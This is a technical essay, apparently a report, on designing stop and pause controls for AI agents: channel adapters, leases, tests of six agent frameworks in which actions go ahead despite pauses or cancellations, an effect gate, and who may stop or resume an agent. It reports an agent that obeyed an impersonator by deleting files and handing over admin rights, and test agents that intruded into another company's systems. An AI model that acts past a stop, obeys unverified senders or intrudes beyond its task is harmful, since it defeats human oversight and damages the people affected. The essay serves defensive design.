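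In Pinecall, resuming the entire agent clears the pauses at all levels. Suppose one employee pauses the agent for a customer who has made a legal threat, and another pauses the whole agent for an hour's maintenance. When the second employee resumes it, the agent can write to that customer again, although nobody decided that it should. Pinecall's sample control panel program also answers "ok" as soon as it has called the pause function. The server's confirmation arrives as a separate event, so the "ok" shows only that the command was sent.

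### One stop for every channel

The recommended design combines parts that exist in different products. The first is an adapter, a small program for each channel that turns a click, a phrase, a key press or an email into the same command. Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026) propose such adapters in *A2H*. In their case study, an engineer clicks a button in Slack, and the adapter converts the click into a structured record of who decided what. Their adapters handle answers to the agent's questions. People also need to stop the agent when it hasn't asked them anything, so stop commands need a separate entry point that is always open.

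The command should include its sender, time, channel and scope. The harness processes it outside the model, before any waiting messages. Separate rules determine who may give the command on each channel, and the harness can apply them only after the adapter has identified the sender.

The harness then writes the stop to the shared run state. The open-source library TanStack already has a small version of this in *AbortInfo*, where a request to cancel can set a flag on the stored record of a run so that the program can distinguish a deliberate cancellation from other aborts. Joshi recommends checking for a stop before every tool start and every new model request, because with only one check per step, a tool could still start after the stop was issued. Helper agents and scheduled jobs have to read the same record. Each pause or stop should be a separate entry in it, so that lifting one leaves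 the others in force.

Repeating a stop should do no harm. People press a button again when nothing seems to happen, and a control that toggles between stop and resume would restart the agent on the second press. GoClaw treats "stop stop stop" as one stop. Delayed stops are harder to handle. Suppose an owner emails a stop at 2:00, stops the agent by phone at 2:01 and resumes it at 2:15, and the email arrives at 2:20. The harness can compare when the email was sent with when the agent was resumed, leave the agent running and report what it did. If the email's timestamp is unreliable, the harness should pause the agent and ask the owner.

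People also need a second way to send a stop when a channel is down. A stop page on the same server as the agent's chat adds little, because a server failure takes down both. A phone number or a page hosted by another company is better. People can tell when to switch to it only if confirmations normally arrive within a stated time, such as ten seconds. Confirmation should come from the record of stopped work, not from the adapter that passed on the order.

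Finally, part of the agent may lose contact. For example, a helper agent on another computer may be unable to receive a stop command. The remedy is to give the helper a lease, which is a permission that expires after a short period. The helper must then reach the shared run state and renew the lease, or halt. *Nexus* (2026), from Nexilume Research, describes a platform for agents on many devices that uses expiry and repeated checks separately. The platform removes a device from its directory unless the device renews its registration, and it rechecks permissions while the agent is working. In six trials, the researchers revoked a permission after the agent had used it to read something, and the platform blocked the next write every time. The trials used a working connection, so they support the repeated check but do not test expiry when contact is lost.

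The length of the lease limits the damage. An agent that sends an email every five seconds can send up to twelve more emails on a one-minute lease. A five-second lease would cut that to about one, but the agent would halt at every brief network fault. When a lease expires, the agent should follow the planned ending for its current tool.

The lease should depend on contact with the record, not with the owner, because an owner who goes out of range has not asked the agent to stop. OpenClaw deliberately lets accepted work continue after the owner's app disconnects, but it still checks later actions against any access revoked in the meantime.

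### What a false stop costs

The more phrases and sounds a harness accepts as a stop, the more often it halts work that nobody wanted stopped. "Wait" was one of OpenClaw's original six stop words but is missing from the current list. OpenClaw gives no reason in its documentation. One possible reason is that people type "wait" when they are about to correct themselves, as in "wait, I meant Tuesday", and aborting the run would be an excessive response.

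A simple calculation helps to decide whether to halt on an ambiguous message. Let *p* be the probability that the person really wants a stop, *L* the harm from ignoring a real stop, and *C* the harm from halting by mistake. Halting is the better choice when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*). Suppose a needless pause wastes two minutes of the owner's time and a missed stop means an hour of restoring emails. The threshold is 2/62, or about 3%, so the harness should pause even if only one in thirty such messages is a real stop.

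If a mistaken halt wastes twenty minutes, for instance because someone has to check a batch of payments, the threshold rises to 20/80, or 25%. A mistaken pause does less harm than a mistaken stop, so a reasonable rule is to stop on an exact phrase and to pause on anything that only resembles one, with a question such as "Paused. Stop or continue?" The harness should send that question itself, in fixed words, and hold the work until somebody answers.

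The calculation treats each message separately, so it leaves out how people react to repeated false stops. GoClaw advises against switching off the panic phrase but allows it, and a user irritated by false stops may well do so. A pause that needs an answer also lasts a long time when the owner is asleep. For overnight work, it makes sense to accept fewer phrases on busy group channels and keep one unmistakable control, such as a button.

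### A stop by phone, worked through

Suppose an events company has one agent that works on Telegram, Slack, phone and email. At 2:00 p.m., it is emailing a price list to forty clients, one every ten seconds. A helper agent is answering a colleague in a Slack thread. Two more instructions are waiting on Telegram, and the agent is due to call a venue at 2:30. The owner, in a taxi, realizes that the prices are wrong and calls the agent's number.

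The agent answers, and the owner interrupts its greeting and says, "Stop everything." The phone adapter silences the agent's voice as soon as it detects speech. When the transcript arrives, the adapter finds a listed phrase in it and checks that the caller is the owner. It then sends the harness a stop command that covers all work. The harness writes the command to the shared run state, then cancels the two waiting instructions and the call to the venue.

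Fourteen emails have gone out by now. Before the fifteenth, the harness checks the record, finds the stop and refuses the tool call. The helper agent in Slack gets the same refusal when it next tries to look something up. On the phone, a prewritten message tells the owner that the agent has stopped, that fourteen of forty emails have gone out and that one planned call will not take place. The numbers are filled in from the record. The harness sends the same message by Telegram and email. In Slack, it changes the session's status and adds a line to the thread so the colleague knows why the answer broke off.

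The owner does not fully trust the phone, so they also type "stop" on Telegram. Because the agent is already stopped, the harness changes nothing and repeats the confirmation.

If the helper agent runs on another computer that has lost its connection, the harness cannot truthfully report that everything has stopped. It can report that one helper has not confirmed the stop and that the helper's permission runs out at 2:02. If the taxi enters a tunnel and the call drops before the owner finishes speaking, the adapter has no complete phrase to act on. The owner hears no confirmation, so they know to try Telegram once they have a signal again.

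### Testing that the channels behave alike

Adapters written to the same specification can still behave differently, because developers change one and forget another. Joshi found this in a harness with only two ways of running. Its engine, which runs the agent's steps, could run directly or serve a window through a pipe, a link between two programs on the same computer. Joshi had recorded the expected behaviour for both, but the regular tests, which all passed, covered only the direct version. When Joshi ran every scenario both ways, 32 recordings and six test files for the served version were found to have been failing unnoticed.

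Such a comparison is called a parity test. Joshi's version runs each scenario both ways and compares the model requests, log, tool results, output and exit code. Only 41 of the 65 scenarios could run through the pipe, so the other 24 were not compared. Joshi has no record of a run in which all the comparisons passed. These results come from one developer's harness and do not measure how often chat channels diverge. Still, an agent on Telegram, Slack, phone and email depends on software from several companies, any of which can change its software without notice.

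A parity test would send the same stop order through every channel's adapter at the same five points in a scripted task: while the model is writing, during a tool call, between two tool calls, while messages are waiting, and while a helper agent is working. A scripted stand-in for the model makes the runs cheap and repeatable. After each run, the tester compares the entry in the shared run state, the messages left in the queue, the first action the harness refused, and the confirmation on each channel. Testing four channels with twenty stop phrases at all five points takes 400 runs, which a computer can repeat after every code change.

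Some differences between channels are legitimate. An emailed stop arrives later than a click, and only the phone channel has key presses. Joshi's rule is to name every intended difference in the test, so that any other difference counts as a failure. Joshi also recommends numbering events instead of using clock times to decide whether an action came after a stop, since two events can fall in the same millisecond.

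Developers should also check that the tests detect mistakes. Joshi does this by planting small errors in a copy of the program and checking that the recordings catch them. For stops, a developer could delete "stop openclaw" from the Telegram adapter alone, or let the Slack adapter confirm before the harness has written the record. If every test still passes, they would miss the same mistake in the real program. Scripted tests cannot cover the outside services, so someone should also periodically send a real stop through each live channel while a harmless task is running, and time the confirmation.

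## Whether actions cease once a stop is accepted

An email or a payment may still go out after a harness has received, recorded and confirmed a stop on every channel. This can happen when the harness is running several actions at once, or when it restarts unfinished work after a pause. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) looked for such late effects in six agent frameworks, which are code libraries for building a harness. His findings apply to the versions current in July 2026, and later releases may behave differently.

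Khan starts from what people expect when they pause or stop an agent, and turns it into four conditions:

1. Between a pause for approval and the person's decision, no gated effect of the run happens.
2. An effect that the person rejects never happens.
3. When the run resumes, each effect happens at most once.
4. Once the caller has learned of a cancellation or a timeout, no further effect of the run happens.

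A run is one piece of work that a person can cancel as a whole, and a gated effect is one that the stop controls should hold back. The effect happens when the tool can no longer withdraw it, for example when a mail server accepts an email. A tool can keep drafting an email after a stop without breaking any of the conditions, provided it never sends the email.

No framework explicitly promises to meet all these conditions. Khan infers them from the controls' names and the documentation. LangGraph, one of the six frameworks, offers a way to "pause graph execution", and the graph is the whole workflow. He calls each failure a mismatch between what people expect and what the software does, and leaves the maintainers to decide which ones are bugs.

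### One refund, four failures

Suppose an online shop's agent may refund a customer only after a manager approves. A customer wants $80 back for a broken kettle.

In a single step, the agent requests the refund and emails the customer that the money is on its way. Neither action depends on the other's result, so the framework runs them on parallel branches to save time. The approval request suspends only the refund's branch, so the email still goes out, and the customer reads it before the manager rejects the refund.

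A faster decision from the manager would not help, because in every failing test the parallel action finished before the framework returned control to the program that could pass on a decision. Khan varied the pause on LangGraph from zero to two seconds, and the action went ahead in all 20 runs at each length.

The second failure occurs when work resumes. Suppose the step first gives the customer a $10 voucher as an apology and then asks for approval of the refund. The manager approves an hour later. Some frameworks restart an interrupted step from its beginning, so the customer receives a second voucher. Restarting makes it easier to recover from long pauses and crashes, but it is safe only if the step had just looked things up and not changed anything before the interruption.

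Cancelling can fail when a program runs slow work in the background. After the manager approves, the refund tool spends several seconds finding the original card payment before it sends the money. The harness runs this job in a worker thread, a separate line of execution within the same program, so that other work can continue. The manager then notices that the amount is wrong and cancels. The harness stops waiting for the thread and reports the cancellation, but the thread keeps running, finds the payment and sends the $80.

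A time limit can fail in the same way. If the harness allows ten seconds and the search takes twelve, the harness reports a timeout and the refund goes out anyway. An employee who trusts the report may then make the refund by hand, and the shop pays twice.

### What happened in six frameworks

Khan tested for each failure with the smallest workflow that could show it. He used no language model, so any failure had to come from the framework and each test gave the same result every time. Ordinary functions stood in for the agent's actions and added a line to a log when a real effect would have happened. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure. He repeated the tests in at least three separate environments and got identical results.

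| Framework | Parallel effect during a pause | Effect repeated on resuming | Effect after a reported cancellation | Effect after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval step before the action | Not tested | Yes | No, but the effect came after the deadline and the report came later still |

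All five frameworks that pause for approval before an action let the parallel action run. These are four independent designs, since LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph. CrewAI collects human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no pause for a parallel action to bypass.

The differences in the other columns show that developers can avoid some of these failures. Three frameworks keep a record of completed work and do not repeat it. OpenAI's framework does not allow its own time limit to be set on a tool that it could not interrupt, so the developer learns of the problem before the agent runs.

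Whether a cancellation works can also depend on how the tool runs, which the person pressing the button cannot see. In three of the Python frameworks, a tool stopped cleanly if its code regularly handed control back to the main program, but not if the same tool ran on a worker thread. In LangGraph.js, even a tool that regularly handed back control kept running after the cancellation.

Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them on LangGraph to check that the parallel failure did not depend on hand-made examples. Each workflow had three to eight actions, one randomly placed approval request, and one to three effects. LangGraph runs a workflow in rounds, starting every action that is ready and waiting for all of them to finish before the next round. All 577 effects that shared a round with the approval request happened during the pause. None of the 331 effects on other branches in later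 rounds did, nor did any of the 363 effects that followed the request on its own branch.

The shop's developer can therefore fix the refund by making the email depend on the approval, so that the email falls in a later round. This works for pairs of actions the developer has thought of. But in many agents, the model chooses which actions to request together.

### How often models ask for parallel actions

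Khan gave several models ten short tasks, each with one consequential tool and two that only looked things up, and ran each task 100 times. GPT-4o requested the consequential action together with a look-up in 14% of the runs in which it used the consequential tool. The rate was 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for DeepSeek V4-flash. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was 8% through one hosting service and almost zero through another, so the software between the model and the harness can affect the rate as much as the model does.

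He then connected live models to LangGraph on three of these tasks, chosen because they tend to trigger the pattern. In 215 of 1,200 runs, a consequential action went ahead while the workflow was waiting for approval. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama for 56, Claude for 26 and a DeepSeek model for none. Every time a model requested parallel actions, the consequential action went ahead during the pause. GPT-4o produced the same failure in 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex and 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js.

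These numbers depend on both the models' behaviour and the workflow Khan designed. The models paired a consequential action with harmless look-ups, but his workflow put the approval request and the consequential action on separate branches. The random workflows suggest that if a developer attached the approval to the action itself, LangGraph would hold the action and let only the look-ups through. The 215 runs show that live models can set off the failure in a vulnerable workflow, but not how many real workflows are vulnerable.

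On more natural tasks, models mostly acted one step at a time. Khan recorded GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. The models requested consequential actions in 71 replies and never combined one with a look-up. GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in nine of its 52 such replies, while Claude never did. Khan concludes that the gap was latent in this work, because the frameworks would have allowed the failure but the models rarely created the conditions for it.

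A model may request several actions in one reply when a task calls for two effects, such as refunding a customer and telling them about it. Khan wrote five tasks of this kind, such as releasing a piece of software and announcing it, and GPT-4o requested both actions in the same reply in all 500 runs. Such tasks are common in τ-bench, where 45 of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks need at least two consequential actions. Relying on a model to request one action at a time would be unwise, because that habit can change with the next model and nothing in the framework enforces it.

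Khan also searched public bug trackers and found thirteen reports of such failures. Six concerned repeated work, two cancellation, and five the handling of several approval requests at once. Nobody reported that an action had gone ahead while they were deciding about it. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the person deciding may never learn when the action took place.

### Saving progress does not hold actions back

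One response is to use software that keeps better records, such as Temporal, an engine for long-running business processes. It logs the result of every completed action and can rebuild a process from the log after a crash. Khan shut down the program during an approval wait, delivered the decision, and had a fresh copy replay the whole history. The action completed before the wait happened only once, so the customer in the refund example would get one voucher.

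The log did not help with the other failures. A parallel action still went ahead during the wait, and a later rejection could not undo it. An action also took effect after Temporal had reported a timeout. After a cancellation, the outcome depended on whether the tool sent heartbeats, the regular signals Temporal uses to deliver its cancellation notice. A tool that sent heartbeats received the notice and changed nothing, but the same tool without them still took effect. Temporal's documentation describes this cancellation behavior and does not suggest that waiting on one branch pauses the others, so Khan does not count these results as departures from documented behavior.

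LangGraph can save a run's state too, but the parallel action finishes within the same round whether or not the state is saved afterwards. Saving can also introduce a fault. Khan found that under one setting, LangGraph could store a finished action and the next saved state in either order. After a crash at the same point, one computer repeated the action and another did not. Other developers reproduced the repetition.

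### A command that outlived Ctrl-C

Joshi found the cancellation failure in a much simpler setting, with one harness running one command. Four seconds into a 30-second command, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C, the usual way to interrupt a program in a terminal. The harness immediately recorded that the command was "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and made its change, and the harness exited only after the command finished. This happened in all three trials. In another run, a command with a three-second limit finished after the harness had recorded a timeout.

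Joshi sets out each design decision on a card with conditions that a test can check. Card S2 deals with stopping and has five.

| Condition on card S2 | Joshi's harness |
|---|---|
| After it accepts a stop, the harness starts no tool and sends no request to the model | Passed |
| The harness withdraws every open approval request | Passed |
| Helper agents stop, and their results name who stopped them | Passed |
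| The harness later tells the model only what is true | Failed |
| The harness runs its closing routines and exits with the correct code | Failed |

The harness met the first condition in the Ctrl-C trials because it started nothing new. A test also has to check work already in progress, because a developer who tested only for new actions would have called the stop a success. To deal with work in progress, Joshi suggests ending the command's whole process group, meaning the command and the programs it has started. When Joshi killed the harness itself instead of pressing Ctrl-C, the command ended with it in all three trials. An abrupt end is right only for some actions, as the stop categories for machines showed.

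The false record can cause harm later. If the command had been the refund, the model would read that the refund never finished and might send it again when work resumed. Joshi's harness also exited with code 0, which by convention means success, so a program waiting for the agent could start the next job as if the agent had not been stopped.

Pending approval requests need the same care. Suppose someone stops the shop's agent while the refund request is on the manager's screen. If the manager then clicks "Allow", a poorly designed harness will make the refund despite the stop. Under Joshi's rule, the stop withdraws the request, and the harness rejects any later answer and tells the model that nobody turned the refund down. Otherwise the model may treat the stop as the manager's refusal and never propose the refund again. For the same reason, Joshi recommends different wording for actions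 that did not run, actions that did not finish and actions that another agent stopped.

These results come from a mode in which the harness runs a single task and exits. They show that the failure can occur without parallel branches or multiple agents. They also suggest that a single successful test proves little, since one of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs and Joshi never found the cause. The card recommends testing a stop at every phase of the agent's work, and repeating the test thirty times for the phases most prone to timing errors, such as while an approval request is open.

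### Stopping helper agents

The shop's agent may have asked a helper agent to write the email, and that helper may have asked another to translate it. A stop has to reach both helpers. In the bug reports Khan collected, users complained that a cancellation did not reach the deepest active agent. One user described a LangGraph workflow nested inside another that kept running after the outer program cancelled it.

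To stop the helpers, as Card S2 requires, the harness should first record the stop for the parent agent and refuse to start any more helpers for it. Otherwise, a helper that starts just after the harness lists them would keep running. The harness can then use its record of which agent started which to find every helper, including those started by other helpers, and enter a stop for each in the shared run state. Each helper finds the entry at its next check.

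The harness should also end the helpers' running commands, or bring them to their planned ending, and withdraw any approval requests the helpers have made. Joshi warns that a command a helper started early can survive the stop. Joshi's test therefore starts two helpers, stops the parent, and looks for processes that are still alive instead of relying on the helpers' status. In 15 of 88 runs of Joshi's harness, at least one process that a tool had started was still running a second after the harness exited.

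A stop should apply to an agent and its helpers, but not to its parent. If a person stops only the translator, the parent agent writing the email can carry on with other work. The parent needs to be told that a person stopped the translation. If it receives only a report that the translation failed, it may well start another translator.

### An effect gate

Khan argues that a framework with parallel branches has three options. It can make consequential actions wait for one another, which is slower. It can accept that some of them will still happen during a pause. Or it can check each effect just before it happens, using a component that does not depend on the order in which the branches run. This component could be part of the framework, but Khan built his as a separate program so that it can serve several frameworks without relying on each one to fix its own faults.

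This program, SoundGate, is an effect gate. Before a tool makes a change, it sends the gate the identifier of the run, a key that names the effect, such as "refund for order 5512", and a note of whether the effect needs approval. The gate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this effect, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this effect, refuse.
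4. If the effect needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only after a release. In the refund example, the gate holds both the refund and the email if both are marked as needing approval. When the step runs again, the gate detects the voucher's repeated key and blocks the second voucher. When the worker thread finds the card payment after the manager has cancelled, the gate blocks the refund and the money stays in the shop's account, although the thread has done some unnecessary work.

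Khan reran his failing tests with the gate in place, and it blocked every failure on all six frameworks. In the 1,200 live runs, actions that went ahead during a pause fell from 215 to zero. He also ran τ-bench's shop tasks with and without the gate, 20 conversations each way, and had it approve every change immediately. The gate refused none of the 20 legitimate changes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, in conversations that lasted more than half a minute. A version that saves each decision to disk before answering, so that it survives a crash, takes roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds, which is still far less time than a manager needs to read a request.

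The rules leave several decisions to the developer, including which effects to mark with the note about approval. The gate releases an unmarked effect even while another effect of the same run is on hold, so an unmarked email would still go out while the refund waits. If a pause should cover everything the agent does, the developer has to mark every consequential effect or have the gate check the shared run state as well. A rejection applies to only one effect, so the manager has to reject the email separately.

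If a tool generates a new key for each attempt, the gate cannot detect a repeated voucher. If the key identifies only the order, the gate will block a legitimate second refund for another item in the same order. The gate records only that it released an effect, not whether the effect succeeded. If the payment company rejects the refund because of a technical fault, the gate will treat another attempt under the same key as a duplicate, and someone has to find out what happened before trying again.

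If each helper agent has its own run identifier, cancelling the parent's run does not block the helpers' effects. Sharing the parent's identifier solves this, but then nobody can use the gate to cancel just one helper. A more flexible design would also send the gate the run identifiers of every agent above the helper, and the gate would refuse the effect if any of those runs had been cancelled.

A gate cannot recall an effect it has already released. If the refund is on its way to the payment company when the manager cancels, it may still go through, and someone will then have to correct it. The stop confirmation should therefore list any released effects whose outcome is not yet known.

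All of this depends mainly on every effect passing through the gate. Khan's addition to each tool is short, with 22 lines of shared code for the Python frameworks, but developers first have to find every tool that can change something. If they miss the one that issues vouchers, it keeps running without the gate and nobody notices. A general command line is even harder to route through the gate.

The operating system can close much of this gap. Khan confined the tools so that they could reach nothing on the network except the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to contact an outside service, which is inconvenient but safe. A program outside the confined area has to carry out the network actions that the gate releases. Blocking the network doesn't prevent a tool from changing files on the same computer, so Khan used separate operating-system rules for file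 changes.

The agent also depends on the gate to work. If a tool cannot reach the gate, the tool must not act, since otherwise anyone could bypass the gate by crashing it. When Khan killed the gate mid-run, the next action did not happen. After a restart, the gate still recognised an effect it had released before the crash. If a shop adopts this design, its refunds will have to wait while the gate is down.

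### Checkpoints in the agent's code

A simpler approach puts the check inside the agent. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a version of OpenClaw for regulated organisations such as banks and hospitals. Between actions, the agent's code calls a function named "checkpoint". If an operator has paused the session, the function waits until someone resumes it. If the operator has stopped the session, the function raises an error that ends the work. A separate command stops all sessions at once.

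Metere prefers stopping at a checkpoint to ending the work by force, because a program that halts partway through a change can leave its data in an inconsistent state. A checkpoint lets the developer choose where the agent may halt. It also prevents wasted work, since an agent with only an effect gate can keep planning and paying for model requests long after a stop, even though the gate refuses each effect.

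A checkpoint does nothing until the code reaches it. In the refund example, the agent passes a checkpoint and starts the refund tool, and the worker thread begins looking for the card payment. A stop that arrives now won't affect the thread unless the tool has a checkpoint just before it sends the money. The parallel branch that sends the email needs one too. A tool written by another company may have none, and the shop's developer may be unable to add one.

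A missing checkpoint is the same kind of mistake as a tool that bypasses the gate, but it is harder for someone else to catch. The operating system can stop a tool from reaching the network without going through the gate, but it has no comparable way to make a program call a checkpoint at the right moment. Metere also describes a design but does not measure how it behaves with parallel work, and Khan's tests did not include enclawed.

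Checkpoints make an agent halt early and in an orderly way. A gate gives stronger protection against effects that would be hard to reverse, such as the refund, because it can still block an action after the agent's own code has failed to stop it.

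## Who may stop an agent, and at which layer

Every control described so far assumes that the person giving an order has the right to give it. Yue clearly had that right because she owned both the agent and the inbox. But many agents work for a whole team or answer calls from the public. If the harness of such an agent takes orders from anyone, a stranger can control the agent, but if it takes orders only from the owner, a colleague who sees the agent doing damage can't stop it while the owner is asleep.

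The harness needs separate rules for who may stop or pause the agent, who may resume its work, and who may change what it is allowed to do, such as which accounts it can use and how much it can spend. Giving all three powers to a single "owner" role is simple, but it means anyone who can stop the agent can also restart it or raise its spending limit.

Perez recounts a case in which a stranger changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. On the stranger's instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. The shutdown alone would have been a nuisance, but the loss of files and privileges was serious. A harness that let unverified senders stop the agent but do nothing else would have prevented that loss.

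### Why stopping should usually need less authority

Wrongly stopping an agent usually wastes some of its owner's time, while wrongly resuming it may let harm continue. The threshold for halting on an ambiguous message, *C* / (*C* + *L*), also applies when someone suspects the agent is doing harm. Here *C* is the harm from a needless halt and *L* is the harm from a missed one. With the earlier figures of two minutes for *C* and an hour for *L*, the threshold is again about 3%.

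The same threshold applies to resuming, so the agent should stay halted until the probability that it would do harm falls below 3%. A slight suspicion, which any bystander can have, is therefore enough to stop the agent. Whoever restarts it should be about 97% sure that it is safe, which usually requires knowing the task and being able to read the logs.

Aviation regulators work roughly this way. The US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of the second crash, before anyone had established the cause. As Perez describes, it lifted the order about twenty months later, in November 2020, only after specifying the repairs every aircraft needed before flying again.

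The argument assumes that a halt is cheap, which is not true in a refinery. California's refinery rules therefore let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a process hazard, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. By contrast, the Metropolitan Railway in 1898 required drivers, guards and gatekeepers to carry explosive charges that warned a train to stop, and any of them could lay one.

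Many people can safely have the power to remove an agent's permissions, because removing one is a partial stop. Adding a permission deserves the strictest check, because it affects every later task as well as the current one. It should also be a separate action from resuming the agent. A button labelled "continue and don't ask again" combines the two, so a person in a hurry may grant a lasting permission just to get one email sent.

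### Four tests of the rule

Suppose an agent is sending invoices for one member of a thirty-person workplace chat, and another member notices that the amounts are wrong. Any member should be able to pause the agent's work in that chat, because a needless pause would delay the invoices by only a few minutes. The person who gave the task, or an administrator, should decide whether to resume it. The pause should not affect the agent's work from other chats, because the member who paused it cannot see that work and so cannot judge it.

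Such an open control invites misuse. The British train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. But hiding a control can be dangerous. Perez describes how Washington's transit authority did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks, and ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider. A pause control in a chat can be more open than an escalator's stop button because the chat records which account used it. If a member keeps pausing the agent for no reason, an administrator can remove that member's permission.

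A customer speaking to a company's agent has a narrower right to stop it. If a bank's agent begins a transfer during a phone call and the customer says "stop", the harness should halt the transfer without first asking security questions. It should not halt other customers' calls or the bank's fraud checks. But if the caller wants to stop a payment arranged last week, the bank needs proof of identity, because an impostor could otherwise stop someone's rent payment.

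The power to resume a stopped action should lie with the person whose consent it originally needed. If a customer stops a transfer, the bank's engineers should not restart it, even though they have far more authority over the agent than the customer does, because the money belongs to the customer. The bank may still refuse to resume the transfer, for example if it suspects fraud.

Suppose a thief takes an unlocked phone that is logged in to the chat app controlling an agent. If the phone can only stop the agent, the thief can do little more than inconvenience the owner. If it can also resume work, the thief can restart the agent after the owner stops it from a laptop. Resuming should therefore require something not on the phone, such as a security key or a second person's approval. The owner also needs a way to revoke the phone's permission to control the agent.

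A short, memorised stop code would let the owner halt the agent from any phone, even a borrowed one, if they have no laptop. Since the code can do nothing else, anyone who overhears it gains little.

The rule reverses when an agent runs a vital service. Suppose an agent dispatches ambulances, and an attacker wants to halt it. If a needless halt would do three times as much harm as a missed stop, the threshold for halting rises to a 3/4 probability that the halt is needed, so a slight suspicion no longer justifies halting the whole service. A full halt might require two on-duty dispatchers to agree, though either could take a single call away from the agent. Restarting should be quick, because every minute of the halt does harm.

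Attackers have already targeted safety shutdown systems. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because the malware accidentally shut the plant down.

Stricter identity checks make a malicious stop harder but also delay a genuine one. A fallback avoids this trade-off by making every halt less harmful. Perez proposes that the law require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI-related interruption, for example enough to triage patients. If human dispatchers could take over within a minute, a needless halt might do only a tenth as much harm as a missed stop. The threshold would then fall to 1/11, or about 9%, and a single dispatcher could safely have the power to stop the agent.

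### What each channel can prove about the sender

These rules work only if the harness can tell who is giving the order, and channels differ greatly in the evidence of identity they provide. The last column of the table gives a design recommendation for ordinary agents, not for agents that run vital services.

| Channel | What the harness can check | What remains unproved | Orders to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
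| Chat app | The account identifier that the chat service attaches | Whether the account's owner is holding the phone | Pause and stop |
| Phone call | The caller's number, and a code if the caller has one | Who is speaking, since callers can fake numbers and software can imitate voices | Pause, or stop with the code |
| Email | A digital signature from the sender's mail domain | Who was using the mailbox | Pause and stop |
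| Web page | A log-in with a second factor, such as a security key | Whether the same person is still at the browser | All orders, with a fresh log-in for resuming or adding permissions |
| Terminal | The computer account that issued the command | Whether the owner or the agent typed it | Stop, and other orders only if the agent runs under a separate account |
| Webhook | A secret that two programs share | Which person, if any, wanted the order | Stop for work that the sending program started |

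An agent with a command line often runs under its owner's account and could then type the command that lifts its own stop, so the terminal is a less safe channel than it may look. Perez recommends that the checks on an order and the means of carrying it out operate independently of the agent.

For the same reason, the model should not decide who is speaking. The agent that obeyed the stranger had inferred ownership mainly from the display name and the tone of the conversation. A harness can instead compare account identifiers, which do not change when somebody edits a display name.

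People should be able to use some stops without identifying themselves. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child without an account. Perez would require makers of physical equipment that agents control to include a clearly marked manual stop that anyone present can use.

### The layers at which someone can halt an agent

A person with the right to stop an agent may control only part of it. Perez identifies six places where a halt can take effect. The following table adapts them, combining the model with the servers it runs on and separating the harness from its server.

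| Layer | Who usually controls it | What a halt there ends | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | The company that serves the model | New output from the model | The harness, and tool calls it has already issued |
| Harness | The owner or deployer | New tool calls and model requests | Background processes, and jobs on other companies' computers |
| Tools and credentials | The deployer, and the service that issued the log-in | Actions through that tool or log-in | The harness, which may retry or use another tool |
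| The harness's server | The deployer or a cloud company | The harness and everything else on that server | The model, and any copy of the harness elsewhere |
| Hardware | The data centre, the chip maker or a regulator | Work on the chips concerned | Work on other chips |
| Power | The data centre or the electricity company | Everything on that supply | Anything running at another site |

The more agents a layer serves, the more unrelated work a halt there interrupts. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not restore full access until 1 July. Any agent that depended on either model lost access to it, whatever the agent was doing.

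It is usually best to stop a single misbehaving agent through the harness first, because the harness can follow the planned shutdown steps for each tool. If the harness does not confirm the stop within seconds, the owner should revoke the agent's log-ins and then shut down the server. When an attacker may control the harness, the owner should revoke the log-ins first. Cutting the power is a last resort because it can corrupt the logs that show what the agent did.

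A stop control could also be built into the chip. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, who suggests that data-centre chips should run only while they receive an authorising message every minute. This applies the idea of a helper agent's lease to hardware. Withholding the message would stop the chip even if nobody could reach the harness, but somebody would have to decide when to withhold it, and a chip that serves many customers would stop for all of them.

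None of these halts reverses an effect that has already occurred. A sent email is in the recipient's mailbox, an order is in the seller's system and a payment is with a bank, and they remain there when the agent's model, server or power is gone. An order may still have consequences after the halt, for instance when a warehouse ships the goods the next morning. Only the people who control those systems can cancel or correct the email, order or payment.

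### When nobody knows whose agent it is

An agent is hardest to control when the organisation it affects doesn't know who runs it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could protect its own systems, but it had no way of knowing which company to ask to shut the agents down.

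Feldgoise and colleagues point out that whoever has technical control at a given layer may not be the technology's developer or owner. They expect that stopping an agent that escaped without its deployer's knowledge may take several broad interventions and more coordination. Before ordering an intervention, officials would have to find out where the incident comes from, who can act, how to reach them and how to verify the result.

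As a partial remedy, every agent could attach to its requests an identifier and contact details for someone who can stop it at any hour. This would help when an honest company's agent is faulty, but services still need to be able to block agents they cannot identify, because an operator or the agent itself may remove the identifier.

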